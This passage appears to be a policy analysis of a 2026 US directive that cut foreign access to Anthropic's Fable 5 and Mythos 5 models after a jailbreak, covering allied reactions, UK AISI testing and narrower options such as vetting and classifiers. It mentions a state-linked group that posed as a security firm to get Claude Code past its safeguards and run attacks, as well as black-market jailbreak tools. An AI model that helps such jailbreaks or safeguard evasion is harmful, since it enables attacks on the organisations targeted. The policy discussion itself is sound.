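In the House of Lords on 16 June, one peer said that the American government had acted urgently on a security flaw, using the legislation it had. He saw "no sinister or hidden agenda" and noted that American companies had lost access to the models too, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another peer was surprised that Anthropic had seemed reluctant to address the jailbreak, given how much the company talks about safety.

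David Sacks had made a related argument, that the government wanted a repair and issued the order only after Anthropic refused to make one. If so, the order was meant to put pressure on Anthropic, and critics should judge it by the company's response rather than by how many attackers the order stopped. Within 18 days, Anthropic had added a classifier and promised the government more access. This is the most convincing defence of the order, though Anthropic denied refusing and might have made the same repair without being pressured. The argument also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5.

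Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, posted that events had proved his department right to have "kicked Anthropic out of our building". His post was about an earlier quarrel over military use of the company's models and offered no evidence about the jailbreak. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* suggested that the government's main aim might have been to hurt Anthropic, with foreigners as "collateral damage". The earlier quarrel makes this plausible, but officials had also been worried about who was getting access to Mythos.

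Supporters can also say that officials had secret evidence. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, replies that if such evidence existed, the government should have released some of it. The government could at least have said what kind of harm it expected without describing the jailbreak.

### Whom a nationality rule stops

Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Economist that barring foreign nationals from a model is "essentially equivalent" to stopping the developer's research, because so many of its staff are foreign. She called the approach "totally untenable" in the long run. The government seems to have accepted part of her argument when it exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and its approved partners on 26 June.

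Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the directive, had developers in Canada who lost access, according to SC Media UK. Fiona Phillips, a British technology lawyer, told the magazine that semiconductor controls usually set out restrictions in advance, so companies can plan for them. The directive came with little notice and applied even to foreigners living in the United States.

Criminals can get around access restrictions more easily than honest users can. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities and tools for jailbreaking models on the black market. Some people in China were already using Claude despite Anthropic's ban.

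In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Cody reports that the attackers posed as a security company doing authorised tests, and that Anthropic estimated the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got round both the ban on Chinese users and the model's safeguards. A nationality check would have made them find another identity, which would cost a state little.

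Kaiser's point is a weaker objection to a short list of approved organisations, because a stolen passport may be enough to open a consumer account but not to get a fake company onto a list that officials have reviewed. Even so, Ferren writes that reports of unauthorised access to restricted models were one reason the White House changed course.

### What allies lost

The directive made no exception for close allies. The Economist reported that many of them had spent months arranging access to Mythos for government agencies, banks and large companies. Its first account compared their position with that of Russia, China or Iran. A later version, *Donald Trump’s blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), dropped the comparison and added that allies still had Mythos Preview. International Business Times UK also reported this, but its article follows The Economist's too closely to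 count as independent confirmation.

| Who | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| British companies and the public | Lost until 1 July | Only approved organisations were eligible | Only approved organisations were eligible |
| Allied agencies, banks and companies with approved access | Lost until 1 July | Lost, with no clear date of return | Kept, according to The Economist |
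| UK AISI | Lost until at least 30 June | Lost, with no clear date of return | Probably kept |
| Parts of the NSA | Lost until at least 30 June | Lost; some American organisations regained it from 26 June | Accounts conflict |

The Economist did not name any British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand spy agency that had lost access to a model. A former British intelligence official told the newspaper that such agencies would probably regain access to Mythos and that talks were under way.

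The NSA lost access because Anthropic switched off the models for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites an unnamed person who thought the agency might still have access to older versions under earlier arrangements. But it also quotes a post by The Economist's defence editor, who cited an American official as saying that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing. If other Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, the red teams should have kept it too, unless they had moved to Mythos 5 or the separate dispute with Anthropic had ended their access.

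Accounts also differ on who regained access to Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that approved American government organisations and Glasswing participants got it back on 30 June. Anthropic's announcement limited this to a set of American organisations. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. Foreign partners therefore went without Mythos 5 for longer than 18 days.

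Britain asked for an exemption. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who said there were "security issues to consider". Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, complained that another country's decision had cut off everyone in Britain. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about depending on American models. The European Commission said that security measures should not discriminate against partners.

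Allies denied access to an American model have few alternatives. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that an American government withholding a model would sell allies enough chips to train a rival. Chinese open-weight models are easier to get, and if allies adopt them, the restriction will have helped China, the competitor it was meant to hold back.

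Denying allies access can also leave American networks less safe. Much of the software that American companies use comes from international projects, so when a bank in London finds and reports a flaw, it gets fixed for a bank in Texas too.

### Whether UK AISI could go on testing

The Economist wrote that UK AISI was "locked out". Four days after the order, a British minister told the Lords that the institute had tested both models, but she was describing tests before the launch. She did not claim that the institute still had access, and she agreed that the models were unavailable worldwide. Under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give either model to a British agency.

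UK AISI could still test other models. The directive did not cover OpenAI's models, and nobody can stop the institute from running an open-weight model it has downloaded. In July it published its estimate of how far open-weight models lag and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. It later published work on Mythos 5, though it may have done some of the testing before the suspension.

The order was still badly timed, because it cut off UK AISI's access to Fable 5 just as it became urgent to know whether Amazon had found an isolated gap. UK AISI was one of the few bodies that could have told officials, since it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the model that week.

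British access became less certain after the controls ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times report. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said at the launch that it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests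 for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

On 25 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep their next models from UK AISI. OpenAI continued to give the institute at least some help. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and in December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, which it could only have obtained with OpenAI's help.

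### Narrower ways to restrict a model

Officials had other options besides an order against all foreigners:

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality rule | Foreigners who use their real identity | Bought identities, and attackers who are American | Allies and foreign staff lose the model |
| Vetted access | Everyone who is not on the list | Misuse or leaks by approved users | Small organisations may be left out |
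| Stronger classifiers | Harmful requests that the classifiers recognise | New jailbreaks | More refusals of harmless work |
| Delayed release | All public use, for a limited time | Other models that catch up meanwhile | Defenders outside the early group wait too |
| Graduated remedies | Whatever the evidence shows to be dangerous | Threats that grow faster than officials can test | A capable agency and a new law |

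Vetted access comes closest to the defenders-only case in the example. It suits Mythos 5, which has to be able to write exploits to be useful to security teams. The weakness of vetted access is that a large bank can get on a list more easily than the two volunteers who maintain a program the bank depends on.

Classifiers are a better fit for a public model such as Fable 5. They apply to American and foreign criminals alike, and leave harmless uses open to allies. But Anthropic's new classifier also blocked a larger number of ordinary coding requests, so it also hinders programmers trying to repair their own software.

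A delay is easy to enforce and treats every customer alike. The 30 days in the June executive order would take up between a seventh and a quarter of a 4-to-7-month lead over open-weight models, if their developers kept up their pace. The delay could be worthwhile if testers found a serious problem, or if the right defenders had the model during the wait. Under the order, however, defenders get it only afterwards.

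In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) proposes a permanent agency to review AI security, so that the remedy can match the problem. It would have new legal powers for emergencies and protection against capture by industry or politicians. Rasser answers the objection that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that one company's unvalidated claim had already determined what the government did in June. His argument does not depend on whether Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, and he wants the same process for every developer.

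Under such a system, officials might have first tested the jailbreak on harder code in June, and suspended Fable 5 only if the test produced dangerous exploits. Vetted users could have kept their access to Mythos 5.

This process takes longer than sending a letter from the Commerce Secretary, and a dangerous jailbreak could spread before officials finished it. The agency would therefore need the power to suspend a model immediately, with a short deadline to produce evidence or restore access. It would also need far more testers than CAISI can pay for on $10 million a year.

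Rasser's proposal includes a way for allied governments to recognise each other's assessments. The University of Surrey also suggests that countries such as Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such an agreement could have kept UK AISI testing Fable 5 through June. However, the American government would have to accept a limit on its freedom to cut allies off, which it was still exercising in July.
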